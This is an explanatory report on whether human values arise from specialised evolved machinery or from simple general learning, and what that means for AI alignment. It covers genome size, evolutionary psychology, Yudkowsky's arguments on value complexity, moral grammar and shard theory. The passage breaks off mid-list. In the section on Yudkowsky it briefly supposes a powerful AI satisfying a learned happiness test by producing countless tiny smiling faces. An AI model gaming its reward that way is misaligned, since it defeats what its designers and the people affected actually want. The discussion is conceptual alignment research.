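# Do humans learn their values through specialised machinery or simple general learning?

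## What the dispute is about

Value learning in humans is how people come to care about things such as fairness, loyalty and the suffering of others. Upbringing shapes it, since what counts as fair or loyal differs between societies. Genes contribute too, since a cat raised in a human household does not acquire human values. Researchers disagree about how much evolution had to build in. Some think the mind needs a large amount of innate structure that evolved for social and moral life. Others think people acquire their values mostly through a simple, general way of learning, given some rewards and a human childhood to learn from. In psychology and philosophy, this is part of the old argument over nature and nurture. It now also matters to people who build AI systems, because they might be able to reproduce a simple process but would probably need another approach if the process is intricate.

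### The terms

In this report, a *value* is a fairly stable, learned disposition to favour some outcomes or ways of acting over others. Someone who values honesty tends to tell the truth in many situations, including some where lying would benefit them. Calling values learned leaves the dispute open, because a person can learn something with a lot of innate help or with very little.

A *learning algorithm* is the rule by which a brain or network changes in response to experience. In an artificial neural network, a program made of many simple connected units, the rule adjusts the weights, which are numbers that set the strength of each connection. *Experience* is whatever the learner takes in during its lifetime. For a child, this includes meals, scoldings, stories and other people's faces, and for a language model it is text. A *reward function* is the part of a learner that scores what happens,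 and those scores determine which behaviour grows stronger. An *innate drive* is a term in the human reward function that the genes set, such as pain being bad.

A *general learner* is a system whose learning algorithm is not tailored to any one subject, such as social life. It need not be able to learn everything. In *A critique of pure learning* (2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador cites a theorem that every learning method does badly on some kinds of data, so even the most general learner has biases. *Specialised machinery* is innate structure that evolved for a particular task, such as recognising kin or detecting cheats.

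Three methods from AI come up throughout this report. In *reinforcement learning*, a system acts, receives a reward signal, and becomes more likely to repeat the actions that earned more reward. The standard example is a program that learns a board game by playing it and receives a point for each win.

*Pretraining* is the first stage of making a language model. The model guesses the next word or word fragment in a very large body of text, and after each guess the learning algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make the right answer more likely. Nobody grades the model's conduct at this stage, so anything it learns about values comes from the text.

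*Post-training* covers the later stages of training. Developers show the pretrained model examples of the answers they want, or train it to give more of the kinds of answers that people or other models rate highly. Reinforcement learning is one of the tools they use.

### Four places where complexity can sit

Many people on both sides of the dispute agree that adult human values are complex, meaning that a full statement of them would be very long. The usual measure is *description length*, the amount of information needed to specify something, in bits or lines of code. The length of that description doesn't show where the complexity came from.

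| Where complexity can sit | In a person | In a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Learning algorithm and wiring | How synapses change, and how the genes lay out the brain before experience | The training program and the layout of the network |
| Reward function | Innate drives: pain, hunger, perhaps a liking for other people's approval | The score for predicting text, then the ratings and rewards of post-training |
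| Experience | A childhood among other people | The body of text, and the examples used later |
| Resulting values | What the adult cares about | Whatever stable preferences the model shows in its behaviour |

The first three rows produce the fourth. Anyone who had the learning algorithm, the reward function and a complete record of the experience could in principle run the learning again and read off the values at the end. So, leaving aside random noise in development, and writing *K* for description length:

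*K*(values) ≤ *K*(algorithm and wiring) + *K*(reward function) + *K*(experience) + a small constant

If the left side is large, something on the right must be large as well, but the inequality gives no hint which term it is. Experience alone could supply the length, and a childhood contains a lot of it. This is why complex values do not by themselves imply a complex learning process. Zador has a neat example of a short specification with an elaborate result: hand over the rules of Go and ask for whichever network is strongest at it. The instruction fits on one line, and the network that satisfies it does not. (The learner in that example even makes its own experience, by playing.)

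But the inequality is weak evidence for anything further. It allows a simple learner to end up with complex values but doesn't determine which ones. Children from very different households still end up with a good deal in common, and something they share must explain this. It might be specialised machinery, the same few innate drives, or features of nearly all human childhoods, such as being small and dependent on adults for years. Much of the evidence in this dispute is about distinguishing between these explanations.

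The second row is also a separate question from the first, though the two are easily confused. A brain could have a simple learning algorithm and an elaborate reward function. The neuroscientist Adam Marblestone suggested something like this to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in December 2025. Machine learning tends to use very simple loss functions (scores that the learner is trained to reduce), such as the error in predicting the next word. Marblestone said evolution may have produced many loss functions for different areas of the brain, which switch on at different stages of development and together form a curriculum. If he is right, whether the learning is simple depends on whether one means the algorithm or the loss functions.

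### What the size of the genome does and does not limit

Both sides use a rough calculation of how much information the genome can hold. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs. Each is one of four letters, so it carries 2 bits, which gives 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. Zador rounds this up to about 1 gigabyte at most and compares it to an hour or so of streaming video. This information has to specify the liver and the immune system as well as the brain.

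The brain has about 100 billion neurons with upwards of a thousand synapses each, or roughly 100 trillion synapses in total. Specifying which of the 100 billion neurons a synapse connects to takes log₂(10¹¹), or about 37 bits. A full wiring list therefore needs some 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits, about 460 terabytes, which is around 600,000 times more than the genome holds. Zador rounds this gap up slightly to six orders of magnitude or more. Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, count only the cortex, the brain's folded outer sheet, and get a gap of five to six orders of magnitude. Even if each synapse needed only one bit, the list would be more than 15,000 times larger than the genome can store.

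A small animal's genome can hold enough information to list every connection between its neurons. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and Shuvaev and colleagues calculate that a complete table of their connections would take at most 90,000 bits, while its genome holds about 200 million. A person's genome is too small for such a list, so it must hold rules for growing a brain, and the detail has to come from how the brain develops under those rules and from experience.

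A language model is similar. A bare training program runs to some hundreds of lines, excluding the software libraries it calls. The training text runs to trillions of words, and a model with 100 billion weights at two bytes each fills 200 gigabytes. Almost none of that information was in the program. The comparison with a genome is loose, however, partly because, as Zador points out, an animal's brain is the product of two nested processes, evolution over generations and learning within a life, while training an artificial network has to do the work of both. Another possible reason is that people wrote the text, so the model's training experience already contains a good deal of human psychology.

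The calculation leaves open the possibility that much of the brain is innate, because a short program can generate a very large structure. For example, the rule "connect to your four nearest neighbours" can lay out a grid of any size without any learning. Shuvaev and colleagues tested whether a small set of rules could also specify a network that performs a task. They trained an ordinary network with about 600,000 weights to recognise handwritten digits, alongside a much smaller network, with about 2,000 weights, that generated the weights of the large one. The small network stood in for the genome. A new large network built from it got 94% of digits right before any training of its own, compared with 10% for random weights and about 98% for a fully trained network. With the "genome" compressed to about a thousandth of the size of the large network, the figure was still 79%. Shuffling the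 generated weights reduced performance to chance, so the small network had captured the arrangement of the connections and not just their general statistics.

Digits are an easy problem, and this inheritance was narrow. It didn't help when the team switched the task to pictures of clothing, and even slowed learning somewhat. On harder problems, they found that a compressed starting point did help with new tasks. The digit result still shows that a tight limit on the genome is compatible with a lot of ready-made ability at birth.

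Zador is often quoted for the gap between the size of the genome and the number of synapses, and he uses it to argue for innateness. He thinks most animal behaviour does not come from clever learning. For example, closely related species of deer mouse dig burrows of different length and layout, and pups raised by a foster mother of the other species still dig like their biological parents. He also describes a middle case, the cells that map places in a rat's brain. The tendency to form such a map is innate and appears when pups first explore an open space, but the map itself depends on where the rat has been.

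So the 750 megabytes limit how much the genes can specify, not how much structure appears. They also leave ample room for innate rules about social life. If each rule took a thousand bytes to write down, 5,000 of them would take up 5 megabytes, under 1% of the genome. This is only an illustration, because nobody knows how many bytes of DNA it takes to specify a working circuit, but it suggests that the size of the genome cannot rule out even a large set of innate moral rules. It does rule out a brain whose connections the genes list one by one, but nobody in the dispute believes in that.

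### Evolved modules and the universal learner

Two general pictures of the mind stand behind the argument about values, and both are older than its AI version.

The psychologist Leda Cosmides and the anthropologist John Tooby did most to popularise the picture of evolved modules. In *Evolutionary Psychology*, Cosmides and Tooby (1993) argue that the mind is a large collection of circuits, each specialised for a problem that kept recurring for our hunter-gatherer ancestors. They reject what they call the Standard Social Science Model, on which the mind starts nearly blank and a few all-purpose abilities, such as "learning" or "imitation", fill it in from outside. One argument they give is that a single standard of choice cannot serve for both food and mates, because the qualities that make something good to eat don't make someone a good partner. Another is that a learner with no prior expectations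 would face too many possible hypotheses to get anywhere, so evolved problem-solvers come with "crib sheets", or built-in knowledge of their subject. As one piece of evidence, they cite the finding that babies less than ten minutes old turn towards face-like patterns but not towards scrambled versions of them.

Cosmides and Tooby accept that people learn, but they think that instincts produce the learning, and that the useful question about a behaviour is "which instincts caused the learning?" Tooby and Cosmides (2015) still single out the assumption of general-purpose, content-independent learning as the most consequential error of the older social science. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Psychology* sums up their view with the psychologist Steven Pinker's image of the mind as a Swiss Army knife.

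The universal learner view is close to the opposite. It goes back to the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle, who observed that the cortex has much the same layered structure everywhere, whether it handles sight, sound or touch. If the structure is the same, perhaps the procedure is too, and each patch differs mainly in the input it receives. Jacob Cannell put this idea in machine learning terms in *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* (2015). He describes an untrained brain as a prior (the rough initial layout, which makes some things easier to learn than others), an initial utility function (here called a reward function) and a general learning algorithm. Apart from these and a small library of simple innate circuits, he argues, every significant mental procedure is learned.

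Cannell's best evidence for general learning is a 2000 experiment in which Sharma and colleagues rerouted the nerve pathways from ferrets' eyes to the part of the cortex that normally handles hearing. That area developed the edge-detecting cells typical of visual cortex, and the animals could see with it, though less well than normal. Cannell adds that blind people who navigate by clicking their tongues process the echoes largely in what would otherwise be visual cortex. He grants that one old finding seems to favour modules: the same functions turn up in the same places in brain after brain. Zador mentions another finding that is hard to reconcile with Cannell's view: people who lose one small area of the cortex that responds to faces have permanent trouble with faces.

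The ferret result is strong evidence about the cortex and perception, but it has much less bearing on values, because the rewiring did not change the animals' drives. A ferret that sees with its auditory cortex presumably still likes food and dislikes pain. Cannell allows that the innate reward machinery is "somewhat complicated", and he describes the two pictures as differing in how much subject-specific know-how comes from the genome and how much from a lifetime of learning. Someone could therefore agree with him about vision and with Cosmides and Tooby about compassion.

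### How the dispute entered AI alignment

AI alignment is the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what people actually want. Much of its early discussion took place on the web forum LessWrong, whose founding essays, mostly by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, drew heavily on evolutionary psychology. In 2015, Cannell traced this influence to Cosmides and Tooby, and warned that the choice between specialised machinery and general learning affects what we should expect from advanced AI and its dangers.

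The dispute about *values* sharpened in 2022, when the AI researcher Quintin Pope commented on the forum post *How Might an Alignment Attractor Look like?* He wrote that the field takes the human way of learning values to be complex, hard to replicate and dependent on quirks left over from the ancestral environment, and that this is "very, very wrong". He said the belief had mostly formed before the era of deep learning (the training of large neural networks, which now dominates AI), when it seemed natural to suppose that the brain's learning process was as intricate as the immune system. That would make building an equivalent into a machine close to hopeless. Pope thinks a single, fairly simple mechanism accounts for most of it, largely because simple methods have done so well in AI. He accepts that some brain regions are specialised, and objects only to the idea of "enormous reservoirs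 of additional complexity" behind the learning of values.

This account of the history seems broadly right, and Cannell's essay supports it. It shifted the burden of proof, but it doesn't show that the older belief is false, since people can hold a true belief for out-of-date reasons. Pope later said on the podcast AXRP (2023) that alignment researchers should study how people form values, because knowing what human values are and how they arise computationally would help in aligning AI with them.

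The dispute has produced three positions. Moral nativists and many evolutionary psychologists hold that human values need *specialised, evolved machinery*. On this view, much of the complexity of human values lies in innate structure for social and moral life, and a learner without that structure would turn out differently however well people raised it. Pope and his collaborator Alex Turner hold that *a simple general learner with crude rewards* is enough, and that most of the complexity comes from experience. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who works from neuroscience, holds that people have *a general learner guided by specific innate social rewards*. He divides the brain into a learning subsystem, which starts from scratch, and a steering subsystem, which holds the genetically specified drives and reactions, and he has tried to estimate the size of each in lines of code.

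## The case that human values need specialised, evolved machinery

This position draws support from Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing on AI alignment, from evolutionary psychology, and from moral nativism, the view that the mind has innate structure specific to morality. These sources make different claims, some of which would hold even if the brain's learning algorithm turned out to be simple.

### Why evolution left people with many drives

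Natural selection favours whatever leaves more copies of a gene, including the copies that relatives carry. Biologists call this inclusive fitness. But people don't want inclusive fitness. Nobody had the concept before the twentieth century, and people who understand it still use contraception. In *Thou Art Godshatter* (2007), Yudkowsky tries to explain why evolution didn't produce minds that want fitness and work out for themselves how to achieve it.

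Such a mind is possible in principle, he argues. An animal that cared only about reproducing, and knew that starving would prevent it, would eat without needing hunger. But it would have to know in detail what leads to reproductive success, and biologists worked out much of this only in the last century. Natural selection also can't redesign a brain from scratch. Animals were learning from rewards long before any could reason about distant consequences, so those rewards had to be tied to things close at hand. An animal can't foresee that sugary food in autumn becomes fat, that the fat gets it through the winter, and that it will then mate in spring. It doesn't need to if its genes make sugar taste good, because that reward is enough for it to learn where to find apples.

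Yudkowsky thinks our ancestors evolved many such rewards, for eating, making nests, helping siblings and forming alliances, among other things. Once they could plan, they planned how to get the things that already rewarded them. People therefore want sweet food, sex, status and music for their own sake, even when these no longer lead to more descendants. If humans had evolved differently, they would value other things.

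Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, applies similar reasoning to kindness in his essay *Niceness is unnatural*. Cooperation is often useful, but an agent can cooperate purely out of calculation and stop when it no longer benefits. Soares argues that people came to care about others directly because of particular facts about our ancestors. For example, they probably understood other people's minds by using the same machinery that ran their own, which makes another person's pain a little like one's own. An intelligent system with a different history might get the benefits of cooperation without caring about others. This is plausible but hard to check, because we know of only one species that builds civilisations.

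### How complicated and how fragile

Yudkowsky's *Value is Fragile* (2009) adds that losing a single component of human values could ruin the result. He imagines a mind that has nearly all of our values but lacks boredom, the wish not to do the same thing over and over. Given enough power, it might find one excellent experience and replay it forever.

One objection is that boredom is useful to almost any agent, since an agent that never tries anything new gets stuck. The reply draws on the trade-off between exploring and exploiting, a standard problem in AI. A gambler facing a row of slot machines should try several, but once further exploration is no longer worthwhile, he should keep playing the best one. This kind of exploration eventually stops, whereas human boredom keeps driving people to seek novelty. The reply seems right for methodical planners, but it doesn't show that every human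 trait is equally accidental.

In the discussion after the essay, Yudkowsky said evolved aliens were likely to have something like pleasure and pain, moderately likely to have human-style boredom, and unlikely to have a sense of humour.

Fragility in this sense is also a claim about very powerful agents. A person who never tires of one song does no harm, because they can't rearrange the world around it.

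Yudkowsky's *Complexity of value* (last edited in 2016) gives the fullest statement of the underlying thesis. It starts with the philosopher William Frankena's list of things that many cultures value for their own sake, which includes life, pleasure, friendship, justice, adventure and a good reputation. The list can't be shortened by treating freedom, for example, as only a means to happiness. Freedom does make people happier, but an agent that cared only about happiness, and had the power to do as it liked, would do better to ignore freedom and keep a large number of brains at maximum happiness. Most people would think that something was missing from that outcome.

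He contrasts this with finding out facts, which does have a simple core of preferring hypotheses that are simple and fit the evidence. Selection for finding fruit and avoiding snakes gave our ancestors enough of that core for their descendants to work out how planets move. If values have no such core, a learner that gives good answers to familiar moral questions may still go wrong on an unfamiliar one.

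He also offers a counting argument. There are about 10²⁴ times as many strings of 1,000 bytes as strings of 990 bytes, so hardly any 1,000-byte string has a description even ten bytes shorter. If a full statement of human values were 1,000 bytes long, we should therefore expect attempts to reduce it to one principle to fail. But this assumes that human values resemble a randomly chosen string, when in fact a process produced them. The weights of Zador's Go-playing network would look just as patternless to anyone who didn't know that a one-line instruction had produced them.

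Yudkowsky accepts something close to this. He allows that a short program might pick out human values by re-running evolution until a species like ours appeared. He sets that option aside because it would take an unrealistic amount of computing and would create and discard huge numbers of thinking beings. His thesis concerns an AI whose makers must specify its preferences in advance, with no further learning from people. His *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI* (2011) recommends detailed learning from human values.

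Yudkowsky doubted that a crude version of such learning would be enough. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard had proposed training an AI to recognise happiness in faces, voices and body language, then rewarding it for producing happiness. Yudkowsky objected that a powerful AI might satisfy the learned test with countless tiny models of smiling faces. We reject those as smiles because of what we want smiles for, and the AI might not want the same things. Critics have since replied that neural networks learn such concepts much better than his example suggests.

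### Problems that need their own solutions

Evolutionary psychologists reach a similar list of drives by asking what problems our ancestors had to solve. One of those problems was determining what counts as a reward, which has to happen before any learning from reward because the environment doesn't label anything as one. In 1991, David Ackley and Michael Littman simulated creatures living among predators, food and obstacles. Each creature had one network that chose its actions and another, fixed for life by simulated genes, that scored its situation. In early generations most of the scores were wrong, so learning from them could make a creature better at running towards predators. Selection took many generations to produce scoring networks that made learning useful.

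The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller treats this as a model of how animals got their drives, and he expects the scoring part of a real brain to consist of many separate systems. He argues that a single drive towards fitness would do badly because an animal gets little evidence about its future fitness, and gets it late, and because other animals could exploit a drive that was easy to reshape. An animal choosing a mate, for example, has to get the species, sex, age and health right, and it can't learn this by trial and error from the number of its grandchildren.

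Sibling recognition may be an example of specialised machinery. People need some way to tell who their siblings are, because helping a sibling spreads one's own genes and having children with one is risky. Debra Lieberman, working with Tooby and Cosmides, reported in 2007 that people seem to use two cues. One is seeing their own mother care for the newborn, which only an older sibling can do. Younger siblings rely instead on how many years the two lived in the same home. These cues predicted how much people helped a sibling and how much the thought of incest with that sibling disgusted them. They also predicted people's moral views, specifically how strongly they condemned incest between other brothers and sisters.

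The best-known evidence about cheats comes from a reasoning puzzle. People see four cards and a rule of the form "if P, then Q", and must say which cards to turn over to check whether the rule is broken. The answer is the card showing P and the card showing not-Q. Cosmides found that fewer than a quarter of students typically get this right when the rule links arbitrary facts. When the rule is a bargain, such as "if you take the benefit, you must pay the cost", about two-thirds to four-fifths do. She took this as a sign of a circuit for catching people who take the benefit without paying. Critics have replied that people also do well with other rules about what is permitted, so the skill may be broader than catching cheats. Someone can also be very good at spotting cheats without minding them, so the result is not direct evidence about values.

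Neither example requires genes to specify a finished adult mind. Cosmides and Tooby have argued since the late 1980s that genes can leave out whatever the environment reliably supplies. For instance, genes don't need to specify who a child's siblings are if the baby the child's mother nurses is nearly always a sibling. Miller compares this to lung growth, which depends on certain concentrations of gases in the air. Nobody would say that lungs learn their structure from the atmosphere, and he thinks that calling such development "learned" discourages people from asking what it evolved to do.

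That is a fair warning about research, but the choice of word doesn't change where the information comes from. Genes don't have to encode information that the environment supplies, and in terms of description length that information counts as experience. The point about reliable environments therefore makes the evolutionary account more believable partly because the account then needs less innate structure.

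Miller made several of these points in an argument with Pope and Turner, whose theory he thought came too close to treating the mind as a blank slate. He distinguished two meanings of that phrase. In a *mechanistic* blank slate theory, genes build a brain with some basic rewards and leave the rest to learning. A *functional* blank slate theory explains the mind through culture, family and social learning, and leaves out the problems its traits evolved to solve. He thought the functional label fitted their theory better. Miller himself starts with what a trait evolved to do. For example, a jumping spider's secondary eyes watch for predators behind it, and biologists can explain them as protection against death without knowing which genes shape them or supposing that the spider has any idea of death.

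### A grammar of moral judgement

John Mikhail, a legal scholar and philosopher, makes the bolder claim that humans have machinery specifically for morality. He models it on Noam Chomsky's account of language, in which children learn grammar quickly from patchy evidence because innate constraints limit the possible grammars. Mikhail calls the moral equivalent *universal moral grammar*.

His argument draws on trolley cases, and one pair isolates the distinction he cares about. A runaway train is heading for five people. A bystander can switch it onto a side track that rejoins the main line before reaching the five, so they will escape only if something on the side track slows the train. In one version, the only thing heavy enough to slow it is a large man on the track. In the other, a heavy object is on the track and a man is standing in front of it. In both versions the bystander throws the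 switch, one man dies and five people live. But the first plan works only if the train hits the man, while the second would work just as well if he weren't there.

In 2007, Marc Hauser, John Mikhail and others published a large online survey that asked whether it was permissible to throw a switch to save five people from a runaway train, if the train would then kill a man on a side track. When the man's body would slow the train, 56% of people said it was permissible. When a heavy object behind him would slow it, 72% said so. Most people who judged such cases differently couldn't give a reason that accounted for the difference.

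The argument from the poverty of the moral stimulus then goes as follows:

1. People readily judge cases they have never met before, so they can't be remembering the answers. They must be applying some general rules.
2. Those rules depend on things that nobody can see directly. To tell a means from a side effect, a person has to work out what the bystander intended and which events the plan needed.
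3. Most people can't state the rules, so parents are unlikely to teach them in words.
4. The praise and scolding that children receive would also fit many other rules, such as "never cause a death" or "always save the larger number".
5. Children still end up with much the same rules. Something besides their experience must have narrowed the options, and Mikhail concludes that it is innate.

Mikhail also proposes how the mind gets from a story to a verdict. It orders the events by time and cause, marks which outcomes are good or bad, and works out the plan behind the action. He draws this plan as a tree, with the steps from the action to the goal along the trunk and the side effects on branches. The collision with the man is on the trunk if his body slows the train, but on a branch if the object does. In his account, the mind then applies rules much like those of criminal law, which forbid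 intentional killing and battery but allow a harm that is only a side effect if the good done is large enough and there is no better option.

The argument depends mostly on steps 4 and 5, which are also the easiest to doubt. Besides praise and scolding, children hear "I didn't mean to", see adults forgive accidents, and listen to stories about people's motives. Shaun Nichols and colleagues have argued that ordinary statistical learning can draw fairly narrow moral rules from such evidence. The distinction between means and side effects isn't specific to morality either, because anyone who makes plans or follows other people's plans needs it. Children could get the distinction from a general understanding of action, which would leave only a short moral rule to explain.

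The survey also found a smaller difference than the theory might lead one to expect. The gap between the two cases was 16 percentage points, and a majority allowed the switch in both. The more famous comparison gave a much larger gap. In that comparison, 85% allowed a passenger on a runaway train to turn it away from five people and towards one, but only 12% allowed someone to push a man off a footbridge to stop it. However, pushing someone differs from turning a train in several ways, including the use of bodily force, so we can't attribute the whole of the larger gap to the means principle.

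The psychologists Jonathan Haidt and Craig Joseph propose a looser innate structure, a small set of *foundations* that prepare children to learn some moral lessons more easily than others. The foundations include sensitivity to suffering, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. They are innate in the sense that they are organised before experience, but experience can still change them a good deal. Different cultures build different virtues on the same foundations. Psychologists have found a similar bias in monkeys, which easily learn to fear snakes by watching other monkeys but don't learn to fear flowers this way.

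### What would survive a simple learning algorithm

Discovering that the whole cortex runs one simple learning algorithm would weaken Yudkowsky's argument only slightly. The argument is mainly about what people value and how hard that is to write down, and *Thou Art Godshatter* already describes a brain that learns from rewards in a general way. The evolutionary part of the argument does depend on a long reward function. If the rewards turned out to be few and crude, the variety of adult values would have to come mostly from experience, although the values could be just as complicated.

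Yudkowsky also doesn't explain how some of the rewards on his list arise. Taste receptors detect sugar, so it is easy to see how genes could make sweetness rewarding. But he also lists rewards for discovering important truths and forming strong alliances, and no sense organ detects an alliance. The genes may rely on some indirect signal, or people may come to value alliances because of what allies do for them. These explanations differ greatly in how much they treat as innate, and Yudkowsky doesn't choose between them in his essay.

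If humans learn their values through simple general learning, evolutionary psychologists could still keep their claims about function, because natural selection can shape rewards as well as reasoning circuits. The kin cues, for instance, could feed into a reward function without changing the learning algorithm. A dedicated circuit for reasoning about cheats would be much harder to reconcile with general learning, as would a mind made up of specialised problem-solvers. We also can't infer the number of innate parts from the number of problems our ancestors faced, since a liking for other people's approval could help with finding allies, attracting mates and keeping a good reputation.

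Mikhail's argument is the most vulnerable to evidence that general learning is enough, because it is about what a child must bring to learning. If a general learner with no built-in moral rules reached the same judgements from an ordinary child's experience, step 5 would fail. Mikhail could still say that children need an innate grasp of intention or harm, but that is a much smaller claim than a moral grammar. Haidt and Joseph's view is less vulnerable, because one of their foundations could be little more than an innate emotional reaction, such as distress at another person's crying, which a simple learning algorithm then attaches to whatever a particular culture teaches.

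## The case that a simple general learner and crude rewards are enough

Quintin Pope and Alex Turner think a general learning algorithm, some crude rewards and a child's experience are enough to produce complicated values. Pope argues from AI research that the brain's learning algorithm is probably simple. He and Turner also have a theory of how rewards turn into values. Turner argues that genes couldn't install most values directly, even if that would have helped our ancestors. Someone could accept any one of these claims and reject the others.

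### What AI research suggests about the brain

In his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", the computer scientist Richard Sutton observed that when AI researchers tried to build human knowledge into their programs, simpler methods that made better use of growing computing power repeatedly overtook those programs. This happened in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Pope infers that capable general learners tend to be simple, and he expects the same of the brain.

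Pope argues that simple learning procedures work well on new problems for the same reason that simple hypotheses do. A very wiggly curve can pass through every point on a graph and still predict the next point badly. A learning procedure with many parts suited to particular problems should have similar trouble with unfamiliar ones, whether people or evolution designed it. This is Pope's reply to the suggestion that researchers found simple methods only because people aren't clever enough to find complicated ones, and that evolution might have done better.

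This would apply to evolution only if evolution was selecting for general ability. An animal that has to find food in its first week might do better with a procedure that suits its own surroundings and fails everywhere else. So Pope also argues that humans are very general learners. He disputes an essay in which Yudkowsky jokes that people evolved to hunt deer and then argue for a bigger share of the meat, so it is astonishing that Einstein could do physics with such a brain. Pope agrees that a learner built for those tasks would be hopeless at physics. But people are good at physics, so he concludes that they aren't that kind of learner. His conclusion seems right about facts and skills, but we can infer less from it about values, because a general learner could still have very specific rewards.

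Pope also points to weaknesses that people share with artificial networks. Yudkowsky had taken the difficulty of multiplying two three-digit numbers in one's head as a sign that the brain evolved for other things. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, was also terrible at multiplication, although its design was not adapted to life on the savannah. Pope adds that such models have a good deal of social skill, which nobody built in. Artificial networks share weaknesses with each other too. Researchers can make a network mislabel a picture by altering it too slightly for a person to notice, and networks with quite different designs often mislabel the same altered picture. Networks trained on similar data also tend to represent it in similar ways.

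The multiplication example is good evidence against Yudkowsky's point. Long multiplication takes many steps in a fixed order, and neither a brain nor a language model is good at this without writing down the intermediate results. Beren Millidge, who works on neuroscience and machine learning, estimates that the brain has the equivalent of at most about 50 layers of processing in sequence, which makes it wide but shallow. Such a brain would have trouble with long multiplication whatever our ancestors had needed to do. The altered pictures are weaker evidence, since they mainly show that artificial networks resemble one another. And a shared difficulty with arithmetic doesn't show whether an unrelated learner would come to dislike cruelty.

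Pope accepts that some brain regions are specialised and that the brain as a whole can be very complicated. The procedure for training a neural network is usually much simpler than the low-level software of the chip it runs on. Similarly, the brain might need many kinds of cells and chemicals to carry out a learning rule that fits on one page. This distinction is reasonable, but it makes the claim harder to test, because biologists who find another complication in the brain can't easily tell whether it belongs to the learning algorithm or only to the hardware that runs it.

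### From a sip of juice to a lasting value

In 2022, Pope and Turner published shard theory, their account of how values form. *Shard Theory*, an overview from the same year, describes it as a research programme on how the rewards that people and AI systems receive relate to the values they end up with. A shard is a learned influence on decisions that is active in certain contexts. The term is broader than what most people mean by a value, since it covers a liking for doughnuts as well as a commitment to honesty. Turner took the name partly from *Thou Art Godshatter*, where Yudkowsky writes of shards of desire.

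The theory makes three assumptions about the brain. Genes lay out the large regions of the cortex, but the local wiring within them starts out close to random. The brain constantly predicts what it is about to see, feel and think, and adjusts itself when it is wrong. It also has innate circuits, mostly in the brainstem and midbrain, that detect simple events and produce rewards, which strengthen whatever led to them.

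Pope and Turner's main example is a baby who likes juice. Suppose the baby is waving its arms near a pouch of juice and happens to get some in its mouth. Its taste receptors detect sugar and a reward circuit fires. The brain was doing many things at that moment, and it has to work out which of them led to the reward. AI researchers call this problem *credit assignment*. Pope and Turner suspect the brain starts with a fairly crude method, which strengthens the circuits that were active shortly before the reward. Here, those might be the ones that detected the pouch and moved the hand towards it. The next time a pouch is within reach, the baby is a little more likely to grab it.

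So far this is little more than a reflex, and it does nothing when the pouch is behind the baby. But the baby has also been learning to predict its surroundings, and its picture of the world comes to include pouches it can't see. At some point it thinks of the juice behind it, turns round and gets a drink, and the reward strengthens that sequence as well. Later the child can walk to the kitchen for juice, or ask for some. The reward circuit still detects only sugar on the tongue, but the child now makes decisions about juice as an object in the world.

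The circuits that push the child towards juice make up a juice shard. The shard is activated by mental context, meaning the signals that reach those circuits from the rest of the brain, so a memory of juice can activate it, and so can the sight of a pouch. When the child considers what to do, each active shard pushes the child towards plans that would lead to the thing it is about. Pope and Turner call this bidding, although they don't imagine a shard as a little person with its own picture of the world. Neuroscientists describe something similar in the lamprey, a jawless fish. Separate regions of its brain handle fleeing, mating and so on, and each sends a signal to a structure called the striatum, which lets the region with the strongest signal control the muscles. Critics have said, with some justice, that most of what is true in shard theory was already in the research literature.

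A shard can become a lasting value because it affects what the child learns next. A child who likes juice goes where the juice is and drinks more of it, which strengthens the shard. Things that regularly come before a reward can also become rewarding. On AXRP, Pope gives the example of a dog trainer who makes a sound before each treat until the dog finds the sound rewarding.

The same process should produce social values. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a notice from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, where Turner was then a researcher, describes a person who tells a joke and sees a friend smile. The smile triggers a reward, and credit assignment strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as deciding to spend time with the friend. After many such occasions, the person comes to value the friendship.

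This step is harder than the one with juice. A person can get smiles by flattery, so the theory has to explain why most people come to care about the friend and not just the smiles. Turner answers a similar worry about AI by arguing that a reward strengthens the thoughts that produced the behaviour. Someone who told the joke because they were thinking about what the friend enjoys will think that way more often. That could work, but only if the person already has some concern for the friend, or at least pays some attention to them.

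Psychologists have long known that a few experiences can create a broad and lasting reaction. In one experiment, John Watson and Rosalie Rayner struck a steel bar behind an 11-month-old boy whenever he touched a white rat. He came to fear the rat, and then a rabbit, a dog and a fur coat. The experiment involved one child and a fear rather than a value, so it is only a loose parallel. *shard theory is it true for humans*, which assesses the theory using psychology and neuroscience, finds that the theory's emphasis on context resembles this kind of conditioning. But it says the theory leaves out top-down influences on learning, which could make the learning of values less local in the brain. For example, someone who hears that the juice is poisoned stops wanting it at once, without having had a bad experience with it.

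Turner has acknowledged some cases that fit the theory badly. An animal that gives birth for the first time immediately grooms and looks after her young, though nothing has ever rewarded her for it. When a reader asked how simple rewards could produce romantic jealousy, Turner said he didn't know. He guessed that people might pick up the idea from their culture, and that painful experiences of ending up alone might then strengthen it.

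### What genes can find in a brain

Turner's argument about genes begins with an engineering problem. Suppose engineers want an AI to value trees, and plan to reward it whenever its own concept of a tree indicates more trees. They have to write the reward before training, when the AI doesn't have that concept yet, and they can't predict which parts of the network will encode it, or how. Turner calls information of this kind *inaccessible*.

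He argues that the genome has the same problem. A child learns the concept of death, probably in the cortex, where the local wiring starts out nearly random. Even the broad area that handles language varies from person to person, and the location of a single concept presumably varies much more. Genes therefore can't specify a circuit that detects thoughts about death and triggers fear, or one that detects thoughts about family, thoughts about cheating on a partner, or the belief that somebody else has higher status.

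The senses are different, because genes determine where their signals arrive. The cells that carry signals out of the retina are in a predictable place, so genes could connect them to a circuit that detects cute faces and produces a reward. Turner accepts that such circuits are possible. He concludes that genes specify fairly simple things, such as the brain's general layout, its learning algorithms, the settings of those algorithms in each region, and rewards for simple sensory events. People's concern for one another would have to develop from these.

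This claim is about *direct* specification. Nearly everyone develops cells in the visual cortex that respond to edges, and genes help cause this. But Turner thinks the cells appear because they are useful for seeing, and that no gene contains a plan for them. People could come to fear death just as reliably without any gene that refers to death.

Turner sets out the possibilities as a trilemma, in which at least one of these must be true:

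1. Inaccessible information is a problem that AI developers can overcome, and the genome overcame it.
2. The genome overcame it in some way that AI developers can't copy.
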